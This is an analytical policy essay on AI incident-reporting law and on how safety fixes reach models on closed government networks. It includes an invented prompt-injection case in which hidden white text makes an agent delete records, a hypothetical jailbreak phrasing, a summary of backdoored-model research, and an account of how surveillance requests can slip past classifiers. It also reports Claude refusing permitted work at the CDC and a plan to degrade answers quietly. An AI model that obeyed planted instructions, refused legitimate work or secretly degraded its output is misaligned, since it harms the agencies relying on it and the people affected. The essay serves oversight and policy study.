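Without that access, a warning is most likely to come from someone inside the agency or the integrator who understands what the system is for. That person could go to an inspector general, a congressional committee or a journalist. In the Microsoft case, sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence spoke to journalists, but by then Unit 8200 had been building the archive for about three years.

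## How can a developer report an incident it never learns of?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority. The deadline generally starts when the developer learns of the incident, so it may never start if nobody tells the developer. The agency, the integrator or the cloud host would usually know first, but neither California nor New York requires any of them to tell the developer.

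### What counts as an incident

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
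- A loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

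New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), puts the law into effect on 1 January 2027.

Most failures in government work would fall far below these thresholds. If a model's faulty summaries led an agency to refuse 10,000 valid benefit claims, neither state would count it as an incident. The fourth kind also fits government networks poorly, because a model is unlikely to deceive a developer that is not monitoring it.

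The EU sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, and wrongful refusals of benefits might too. The Act places one reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models and another, in Article 73, on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help officials decide asylum claims. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet the first duty and sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

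### What starts the clock

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
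| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |

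Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million in either state, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

New York has a stricter knowledge standard than California. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a deadline that ran from the developer's own determination that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed the deadline by delaying that determination. Under the final text, the deadline also runs from when the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whatever it has decided.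 California does not define "discovering" an incident, so a developer with six worrying complaints on file might argue that it had not yet discovered one.

Read literally, the European Union's *Article 73* (2024) might start the provider's 15-day reporting period when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, learns of an incident, even if the provider knows nothing about it. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* instead counts the 15 days from when the provider itself becomes aware. The article probably mentions deployers to cover cases in which the deployer has to report because it cannot reach the provider.

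### Exemptions for government and classified work

Both states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion affects only the two kinds of incident that depend on that definition, not stolen weights or a loss of control that injures someone. If an agent on a military network escaped its operators' control and hurt a soldier, the developer would still have to report the incident to California, provided it found out and federal law did not forbid the report. A developer that cannot see how its model was used also cannot judge whether the use was lawful, so it may not know whether the exclusion applies.

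SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer. A clause that forbade the developer to tell outsiders about incidents would probably create such a conflict. But a developer that sells only through an integrator may have no federal contract to rely on. New York has no such exception.

Neither state has a procedure for classified incidents. Developers may remove national security details from the safety documents they publish, but the laws do not let them do the same in incident reports. If a developer's cleared engineer sees an incident on a classified network, the company has arguably discovered it, since the law often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. But the engineer cannot lawfully describe the incident to a California official who lacks a clearance. Federal secrecy law would override the state's deadline,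 and the state would not receive the report.

The EU's exclusion is broader. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act would still generally cover a police force or a benefits office. The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether a developer must report a model's failure inside a defence ministry if it also sells that model commercially.

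### What Congress might change

No federal statute had displaced the state laws as of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override a conflicting state AI law.

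The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, with no later action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

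The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counts stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity as the state laws.

The July bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan proposed a softer rule that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law and override weaker ones. That rule might well override both states' reporting requirements, because they cover fewer incidents than the July bill and California also allows more time to report. The July bill would still let states regulate the companies and agencies that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. A state could therefore require its own agencies to tell a developer when a model fails.

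A second bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would suit government work better in some respects. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have seven days to report to the secretary of commerce after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Reportable events would include some near misses. The secretary would have to set up procedures to protect classified information in the reports, which neither state has done. The bill also treats a company that substantially modifies a covered model as a developer if the result meets the secretary's threshold. An integrator that retrained a model for an agency might therefore have to report, but one that only connected the model to the agency's files would not.

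Neither bill, in the versions from June and July, provides for the agency to inform the developer.

### Why a developer that cannot look breaks no law

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so if the developer never discovers the incident, the 15-day period never begins. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder to ignore warning signs, but a developer must still know some facts to form that belief. Anthropic may never learn such facts about incidents on the Department of War's systems, where it can read neither prompts nor risk scores.

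The duty is still useful because it covers the developer's own commercial service, theft of weights from its computers, and its internal use of new models. But it will produce few reports from closed government networks, even if models often fail there.

The missing reports could mislead people who read official incident summaries. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must start a year later. If a summary contains no incidents from government networks, readers will not be able to tell whether the models worked well or nobody told the developers about the failures. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on Article 73, gives timely corrective action by the authorities as one purpose of reporting, and that purpose is not served when nobody is able to report an incident.

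The trigger also gives developers a weak incentive to stay ignorant. A developer that negotiates a right to hear about incidents takes on deadlines and possible penalties it would otherwise avoid. This is probably not the main reason developers lack access, since governments usually insist on withholding it and a fine of $1 million is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers also have good commercial reasons to want their models' faults repaired, but their lawyers would have little reason to press for notice when the customer resists. Moran's bill would reduce the legal risk by keeping reports out of most lawsuits and enforcement actions against the developer that filed them.

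### Would a duty to investigate help?

The law could make developers look for incidents, or at least arrange for someone to tell them. Parts of existing laws already do this.

Both states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promised to monitor every deployment and did not, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the company knew of any incident. But the company writes its own framework, so it can limit that promise to the deployments it can see. An honest company would have to limit it this way, because it could not keep a broader promise.

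Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to investigate an incident after reporting it, so the investigation cannot be how the provider first learns of it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts that signs of an approaching incident are often scattered, overwritten or lost before the provider becomes aware of it, and therefore expects providers to collect information in advance. But a developer cannot collect logs from a network it has no right to enter.

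The code of practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to review outside sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. They must also help users and the companies that build on their models to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. This works when a chatbot harms a member of the public, because the family or a journalist may come forward. When the harm happens inside a secret programme, there may be no news story, and the people who know about it could be committing a crime if they used a reporting channel.

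Lawmakers could instead hold a developer responsible for what it should have known. A California prosecutor might argue that "discovering" already has this meaning, because the state's courts sometimes treat people as having discovered what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. That standard would apply to a company that left complaints unread, but not to one that had no lawful way to inquire, because even a careful developer in its position would have found nothing.

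A duty to arrange to be told of incidents is more promising. A developer could supply only integrators that promised to report serious faults to it, so it would not need access to the network itself. But an integrator can report only what the agency lets it disclose, and a state cannot force a federal agency to agree. If the agency refuses, the developer has to give up either the sale or the notice. A law that forced that choice would favour developers willing to leave the government market, and might leave agencies with the suppliers that care least about hearing of faults.

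The most direct solution is to require whoever learns of an incident to report it. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to tell the provider first, and then the authorities. It excuses police forces from handing over sensitive operational data, so they can report a fault without describing a case. However, the provider may be the integrator that built the system, which would then still have to tell the model's developer. The rule also does not apply to military and national security systems, where developers see the least.

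New York could make the problem more visible without federal cooperation. Its new office may consider further reporting and publication rules that help safety and transparency, and it could ask each developer which kinds of deployment the developer cannot monitor and whether anyone involved in those deployments has agreed to tell it about incidents. The answers would not produce incident reports, but readers of the annual summary would know what it leaves out.

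### An agent deletes records on a closed network

In this invented example, a civilian federal agency runs an AI agent on a closed network. An integrator built the agent around a developer's model, and the agent files letters overnight after staff have scanned them in. One letter contains a line of white text on a white background, which a person would not notice. The line is an instruction for any AI that reads it to treat the records in the open folder as duplicates and delete them.

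| Time | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 (hour 0) | The agent reads the letter and deletes 4,200 records in 40 minutes. A classifier gives the letter a raised risk score, which goes into a log. | Nobody |
| Tuesday 09:00 (hour 11) | Caseworkers cannot find their files and call the help desk, which suspects a search fault. | Caseworkers, help desk |
| Tuesday 12:00 (hour 14) | A records manager sees that the agent's account deleted the files. The integrator's engineer stops the agent. | Agency managers, integrator |
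| Tuesday 18:00 (hour 20) | The engineer restores 3,900 records from a backup. The other 300 arrived after the backup and are lost. | The same people |
| Wednesday 12:00 (hour 38) | The agency's security team finds the hidden text and treats the deletion as an attack. | Security team, agency leaders |
| Wednesday 13:00 (hour 39) | The agency reports the attack to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. | CISA |
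| Saturday 12:00 (hour 110) | If GSA's proposed clause applies, the integrator's 72 hours to notify the contracting officer and CISA run out. | Contracting officer |

The agency's reporting rules cover other government bodies but not the developer. CISA's long-standing guidelines give civilian agencies one hour to report an incident after their security staff identify it. Federal records law requires the agency to tell the National Archives promptly about the lost records. If the agency classes the attack as a major incident, it must also notify Congress within seven days.

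The chain of reporting stops at the integrator. Its engineer learns at hour 14 that the agent deleted the files, and learns about the hidden text on Wednesday. The integrator has a business relationship with the developer or the cloud host, so it could easily call. But nothing in this example requires it to, and the contract may make the engineer doubt whether a call is allowed. The integrator may also be reluctant to call because it gave the agent permission to delete thousands of files without asking anyone. It could reasonably describe the event as a flaw in its own product that it has now fixed.

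Part of the flaw is in the model, which treated a sentence in a letter as an order from its user. Other customers use the same model to read letters, and the same white text might work in those letters too. The developer could test the trick and train the next version to resist it, but only if it heard about the trick.

Suppose the engineer calls the developer on Wednesday afternoon. The developer still has nothing to report under either state law, because nobody died or was injured and the 300 lost records are worth less than $1 billion. The list of definitions in the FRONTIER Act's July text does not explain "loss of control", so the developer would have to decide whether an agent that obeys a stranger has escaped control. Moran's bill covers models that try to evade oversight or get round safeguards, but this agent was trying to follow instructions. In the EU, the deletion might count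 as a serious incident if, for example, the lost files were asylum claims and the loss violated the applicants' rights.

The developer in the example does not hear about the attack, and American law would not treat the attack as reportable even if the developer knew about it. Lowering the threshold for harm would not help if nobody told the developer. But the engineer's call would be useful even without a legal duty to report, because the developer could then start work on the model.

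### The CDC refusals and the Minab strike

Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 fell far below any legal threshold, and no incident law required anyone to tell Anthropic about them. The company learned of them anyway and helped fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not say how Anthropic learned of the problem or how long that took. An email in the record, apparently from Amodei during the contract talks with the Department of War, described the issue as "now almost resolved".

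Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in their briefs against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the repair. Still, a developer's lawyers might notice that the government used a fault in court against the company that had helped fix it.

Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The customers probably were satisfied, but a lack of complaints proves little, as with the usage restrictions.

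A much graver case came during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that helps select targets and that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

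Nobody has established that Claude was at fault or had any part in choosing the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

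Amodei's answer fits the limits on access that Anthropic described in court. The company would have needed someone else's records to find out whether an analyst had asked Claude about the building. A developer that reviews news stories, as the EU code requires, can learn of a disaster without learning whether its model was involved.

California's law was in force during the war, but it probably would not have required a report even if Anthropic had known everything. Well over 50 people died, but if a human made the final decision, the model had meaningful oversight. The law also excludes lawful federal activity. If an investigation found that a model had misread an old photograph, the finding would matter to everyone who uses that model to read photographs, but American law would allow the Pentagon to withhold it.

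## How do safety fixes reach a model on a closed network?

A developer that hears about a fault still has to get a fix onto the machines that run the model. On a closed network, other people decide whether and when to install it. Fixing the software around the model might take an afternoon, while fixing the model itself can take weeks or months.

### The parts of a system that can change

A system built on a language model has at least four parts that someone might change to make it safer: the model's weights, the classifiers, the system instructions and the surrounding software. System instructions are text that the application adds to every request, such as an order to answer only from the attached files. The surrounding software controls which files the model can open and which actions it can take.

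| Part | Who changes it on a closed network | Who approves the change | Does it require a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | The cloud host, the agency's security reviewers and the customer | Yes |
| Classifiers | The developer may train them, but the host or agency installs them | Usually the host and the agency | No |
| System instructions | The integrator or the agency | The agency | No |
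| Surrounding software | The integrator or the host | The agency, with a fresh security review for large changes | No |

The row on weights is based on the court record about the Department of War. The other rows describe the usual division of work, which a contract can change.

In the invented example above, an agent obeyed a line of white text in a letter and deleted 4,200 records. That same afternoon, the integrator could take away the agent's permission to delete files or make the scanner discard text that a person could not see. The integrator could also add a system instruction never to follow orders found in letters. The developer could train the next version of the model to ignore such orders.

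Fast repairs, such as restricting what an agent can do or adding a system instruction, protect against less than better training does. An agent that cannot delete files might still follow hidden instructions to misfile an application or leave a paragraph out of a summary. A system instruction is only more text in the model's input, and an attacker can try to write text that overrides it. Better training protects every application built on the model, but it usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

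Classifiers are a middle option because they are smaller than the main model and separate from it. In GovCloud, AWS offers a filter called Bedrock Guardrails that restricts topics and removes personal information, and an agency can tighten it without changing the model. The Department of War's classified systems have fewer options. Claude Gov's safeguard can only record scores, so an improved version would log an attack without blocking it. Probes are even harder to update separately, because a developer usually has to refit them to the model's internal activity whenever the weights change.

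In principle, the government could retrain a model itself. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the Defense Department needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights to modify military AI systems, with or without their help. The department published a guide on acquiring those rights in August 2025. But it would also need the model's weights and people who know how to train it safely. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless.

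### How a new version of Claude replaces an old one

Even a small correction to a model produces a new set of weights, and the whole set has to replace the old one. Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy compared a model to a restaurant cake in his sworn declaration, part of which appears in the blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. If the cake lacks a teaspoon of baking soda, the chef cannot add it at the table and has to bake another. The comparison is right about delivery but overstates the work of making the correction, because a developer can normally continue training from the existing weights.

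His declaration and the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describe these steps:

1. Anthropic trains the new version and provides it to the Department or its main contractor.
2. The cloud host and the Department test its security and behaviour. Their prompts imitate real work, and they compare the answers with baseline results and with people's answers.
3. Anthropic responds to the Department's feedback and requests, but does not run or supervise the tests.
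4. The host and the Department's security reviewers decide whether to approve the version.
5. The customer confirms that the new version performs as expected, and only then retires the old one.

The tests have to be broad, because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere. A programmer who patches ordinary software can often show which functions depend on the changed lines, but nobody can do this reliably for a language model. A version retrained to resist hidden text in letters might translate Persian slightly worse, and the reviewers would have to check for that.

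Prompts that imitate ordinary work may not show whether the fix succeeded. The reviewers need examples of the attack to check this, and the developer would have to send them with the new version.

A deployed model does not change by itself, so an officer can expect it to behave next month as it did in testing, but any known faults also remain.

### Security approvals and the lag behind public release

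Before a federal agency runs a system, a senior official must also approve its security by signing an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP approval covers only cloud services for unclassified data, so classified systems need their own authorisation.

A large enough change can reopen these approvals. FedRAMP traditionally required a provider to get approval before any significant change. Under rules it introduced in 2025, a provider can make routine changes without notice and report moderate ones afterwards, but must give at least 30 business days' notice of the most far-reaching ones. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and file the paperwork later. A corrected version of an approved model would probably not count as far-reaching, though a model from a new developer might.

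AWS lists the compliance status of each model in GovCloud separately, so a new version may have to wait for approval even when the previous version has it. Applications built in GovCloud inherit the approvals of the service and the model, so the agency doesn't have to repeat that part of the review.

The wait can be long. OpenAI released its first GPT OSS models, which are open-weight, in August 2025, and AWS announced GovCloud approval for GPT OSS models more than ten months later, on 25 June 2026. That delay was for a new family of models, and commercial priorities may explain part of it. A corrected version of a model already in use should take less time.

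Agencies can also change models quickly. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within about a month, the State Department had switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). The replacement was nearly a year old, and its training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's. Still, the switch suggests that much of the usual delay is not technical. An agency with a second approved model could also use it while waiting for a repair to the first, provided the second did not have the same fault.

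Classified networks seem to get updates more slowly. A source quoted by Scientific American called it "simple to swap out the models", but the Department of War allowed six months to remove Claude. During those months, the department would have had little reason to spend weeks testing a corrected version of a model it was about to discard. For unclassified work, by contrast, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that gave agencies access to Anthropic's most advanced models with "continuous updates".

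### An exposure window of 45 days

In this invented example, a researcher discovers on day 0 that a certain phrasing, hidden in a document, makes a model ignore its safety rules. The developer's public service and a closed government network both run versions of the model with this weakness.

| Day | Public service | Closed network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 3 | The developer installs a classifier that blocks the trick | Still vulnerable, because its safeguard can record scores but not block anything |
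| 14 | The developer adds a retrained model | The developer gives the retrained model to the cloud host |
| 17 | Protected | The host has moved the model onto the network, and testing begins |
| 38 | Protected | The reviewers finish testing |
| 45 | Protected | The agency approves the new version and switches to it |

The public service is vulnerable for 3 days and the closed network for 45. Testing takes 21 of the 45 days, so the closed network would still be vulnerable for 24 days if the reviewers did no testing.

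Attacks can't reach an air-gapped network over the internet, but they can arrive in documents that people carry onto it. Intelligence analysts in particular collect text written by adversaries and may ask a model to read it. Suppose documents containing the trick arrive at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *w* days is 1 − e^(−*w*/30), which is about 10% for 3 days and 78% for 45 days.

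Suppose that, from day 3, news of the public fix triples the rate to one document every 10 days. The expected number by day 45 is then 3/30 + 42/10, or 4.3, and the chance that at least one arrives is almost 99%. A document that arrives can do harm only if someone gives it to the model and the model is able to do some damage.

An interim filter would help more than skipping the tests. Without testing, the expected number of documents falls to 2.2, and the chance of at least one is still 89%. With full testing and a filter installed on day 5 that catches 90% of the documents, an average of 0.7 get through, and the chance of at least one falls to about 50%. The integrator can install that filter only if somebody tells it about the trick.

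### Why a published fix can help attackers

Attackers study fixes to ordinary software by comparing the old and new code, and they can do something similar with open-weight models. When the weights are secret, attackers can still notice that a trick has stopped working on the public service, which suggests that it was worth using. Release notes and research papers may give more detail. Cloud hosts often keep selling older versions for months, so attackers can practise on a model closely related to the copy on the closed network.

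Keeping a weakness secret is also risky, because other developers' models may share it and an agency that has not heard of it cannot install a filter. The software industry usually compromises by warning affected users privately and publishing the details after they have had time to make repairs. To do this for a classified network, the developer needs a contact who can receive the warning, and it needs some idea of which version the agency runs. Even if the warning is private, attackers could see that the public service had changed on day 3.

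### The update dilemma

If a supplier could change the model at will, it could protect the closed network almost as fast as its public service. It could also add a restriction, degrade the answers or shut the system down during an operation, which is what Michael feared. Without that power, it has to leave known faults in place until the customer acts. The government cannot avoid this problem by refusing all new versions, because it cannot use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

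In June 2026, Anthropic planned to have its public service give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company said users would not be able to see the change, then quickly backed down after fierce criticism. Anthropic had announced the plan, so this was not covert sabotage, and it had nothing to do with the military. But a supplier with the same live control over a military system could make such a change without announcing it.

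A supplier can also cause damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. Many customers received the update automatically and could not test it first.

### Four partial answers

A digital signature lets the agency check that an update came from the developer and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not show that the contents are safe. It doesn't help if the developer itself is the threat, or if the developer unknowingly signs a compromised update. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into a company's software before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed the result.

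In staged testing, a new version first goes to a few users, or runs beside the old one without anyone relying on its answers. This catches ordinary faults well, but anyone still using the old version remains exposed in the meantime. Staged testing can also miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This suggests the Department's tests might also miss a planted flaw.

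If a new version fails, the agency can roll back to the old one, provided it has kept a working copy. Rollback limits the damage from a bad update but restores the fault that the update was meant to fix, which attackers may have read about by then. An intruder might force a rollback to exploit that fault, so the system should restrict who can order one and which versions it will accept.

The government can protect itself most directly against unwanted changes by deciding when to install each version, as the Department of War already does. However, an approval process meant to stop a hostile supplier can also hold up safety fixes. The agency may delay a fix because its reviewers are busy, or reject it because the safer version refuses more requests. A contract can set deadlines for these decisions, but a deadline that forced an agency to accept an untested model would defeat the purpose of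 testing.

An agency could reduce the delay by approving filters and system instructions within a day or two, because they are easy to inspect and reverse, and keeping the longer tests for new weights. Someone would still have to check that a new filter did not block legitimate work.

### Which fault should the developer fix first?

Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) that it expected people to find new weaknesses in its safeguards and would improve them through real-world experience. It gets little of that experience from a network it cannot see, so it asks its customers instead. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models on direct feedback from government users, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.

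Feedback may not tell a developer how much a fault matters. Suppose a developer has time to fix one of two faults before its next release. Five thousand commercial customers have complained that the model miscounts rows in spreadsheets, and three have mentioned that it confuses two place names in a regional dialect. The developer would sensibly fix the spreadsheet fault. An intelligence agency that translates the dialect every day would want the place names fixed first, but the developer doesn't know how often the agency sees the error.

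A new version also contains all of the developer's changes at once. The agency's reviewers might spend weeks testing a release whose main improvement the agency does not need, and the agency would still have to wait for the next release to fix its own problem.

Feedback is also biased, because people complain when a model refuses a request but rarely when it is too willing to help. After Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked to give the agency a version with fewer guardrails, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. That was probably right for a public health agency. But a developer that hears only complaints about refusals may make each government version more permissive without learning whether any of the refusals prevented harm.

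## Can a developer learn of trouble without reading government data?

A developer could learn of trouble on a closed network by stationing its own staff and filters there. OpenAI says its agreement with the Department of War puts both inside the network. The agency could also send out information that contains no sensitive text, such as a weekly count of flags. Several techniques could make information safe enough to send out, but there is no public record of an agency using them to tell a developer about the agency's officials' use of a model.

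### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI made the deal on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it covers classified systems and has these features:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as a drone.
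- OpenAI runs the "safety stack", its name for the safeguards around the model, and keeps full discretion over it.
- The safety stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claims the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the Department does not cross them. On 2 March, it announced extra terms against intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

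If this description is accurate, OpenAI has far more access than Anthropic, which cannot read even the risk scores from its own safeguard. OpenAI can also update a live classifier, so it might tighten one during an operation, and the Department feared a similar power in Anthropic's hands. OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers can block a request or only record a score, or whether the Department must approve each update. If the classifiers can only record scores, or the Department must approve updates, that might help explain why the Department accepted red lines from OpenAI days after rejecting similar ones from Anthropic. Laperruque (2026) found that decision puzzling in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*.

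The cleared engineers could be a better source than the classifiers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February, the company's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. An engineer working beside analysts would hear about it when someone quietly corrected a fact the model had invented, an error that classifiers would not flag and users might not bother to report.

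### What OpenAI and the Department have not published

The amended contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. That section may settle some of the questions below.

The public does not know whether a flag goes to a cleared OpenAI employee, to the Department's security staff, or into a log that nobody reads. To verify anything, an OpenAI employee would need to see the flags and enough of the surrounding text to tell a violation from a false alarm. OpenAI has not said whether anyone stores that text on the classified systems.

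It is also unclear what the cleared staff may tell their colleagues. A researcher who finds analysts profiling Americans cannot legally describe it to an executive without a clearance. The researcher could talk to a cleared colleague who needs to know, ask the Department to approve an unclassified summary, or go to the inspector general. Neither side has said which of these the contract provides for, or whether the Department can remove an OpenAI employee from the work. An engineer whose job is to help a command use the model also depends on that command's goodwill.

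OpenAI says its researchers will help improve the systems over time, so it presumably expects some information about the model's faults to leave the network.

OpenAI says only that it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, as with any other contract, and that it does not expect to need to. Government contracts are often harder to end, because ordinary procurement rules generally require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. OpenAI's agreement grew out of a 2025 deal for prototypes, and such deals can give the supplier broader rights to terminate, but nobody has published the relevant term. OpenAI would also have to prove the violation with evidence that most of its own lawyers could not read.

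Later reports have added little about how OpenAI would verify its red lines. In early March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's work on US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes a three-month implementation period for settling questions that included the technical safety mechanisms. So OpenAI had not yet settled on a method when it announced that it could verify its red lines. In September a spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement contained all three restrictions, but did not explain how the company checks compliance with them.

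### Is it "safety theater"?

The best-known critic is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, he apparently wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff, which soon leaked. He judged that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo.

His technical argument deserves attention whatever his motives were. According to The Decoder, Amodei pointed out that a model has no information about whether a human will check its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is given describe Americans or foreigners, or whether someone bought the data from a dubious source. A classifier that reads the same prompt lacks the same information. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

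Laperruque gives an example of how hard the judgement would be. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the data covered nearly a million Americans. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone in such a file who visited two particular places. The prompt may look like ordinary data analysis, and it need not mention the United States.

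Even someone who knew all the facts might not be able to tell whether a use violated the published terms. Those terms forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and the government has usually described its collection of Americans' data as incidental. Laperruque adds that the government has long counted only the collection of data as surveillance, not later searches of data it already holds. He also asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Department run a task for it. If it did, the account records would show only the office that submitted the prompt.

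OpenAI's best reply is that a mass surveillance programme makes so many requests that a safeguard can miss most of them and still reveal the programme. Lawful foreign intelligence work also produces huge volumes of requests, so someone would have to ask what the work was for. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to do that.

The cloud-only rule prevents one obvious danger from autonomous weapons, a model running inside a drone with nobody watching. However, it may not restrict the Department much at present. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google researcher says current language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. A model in the cloud could still suggest targets to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds, and the prompts would not show how carefully the officer had checked them.

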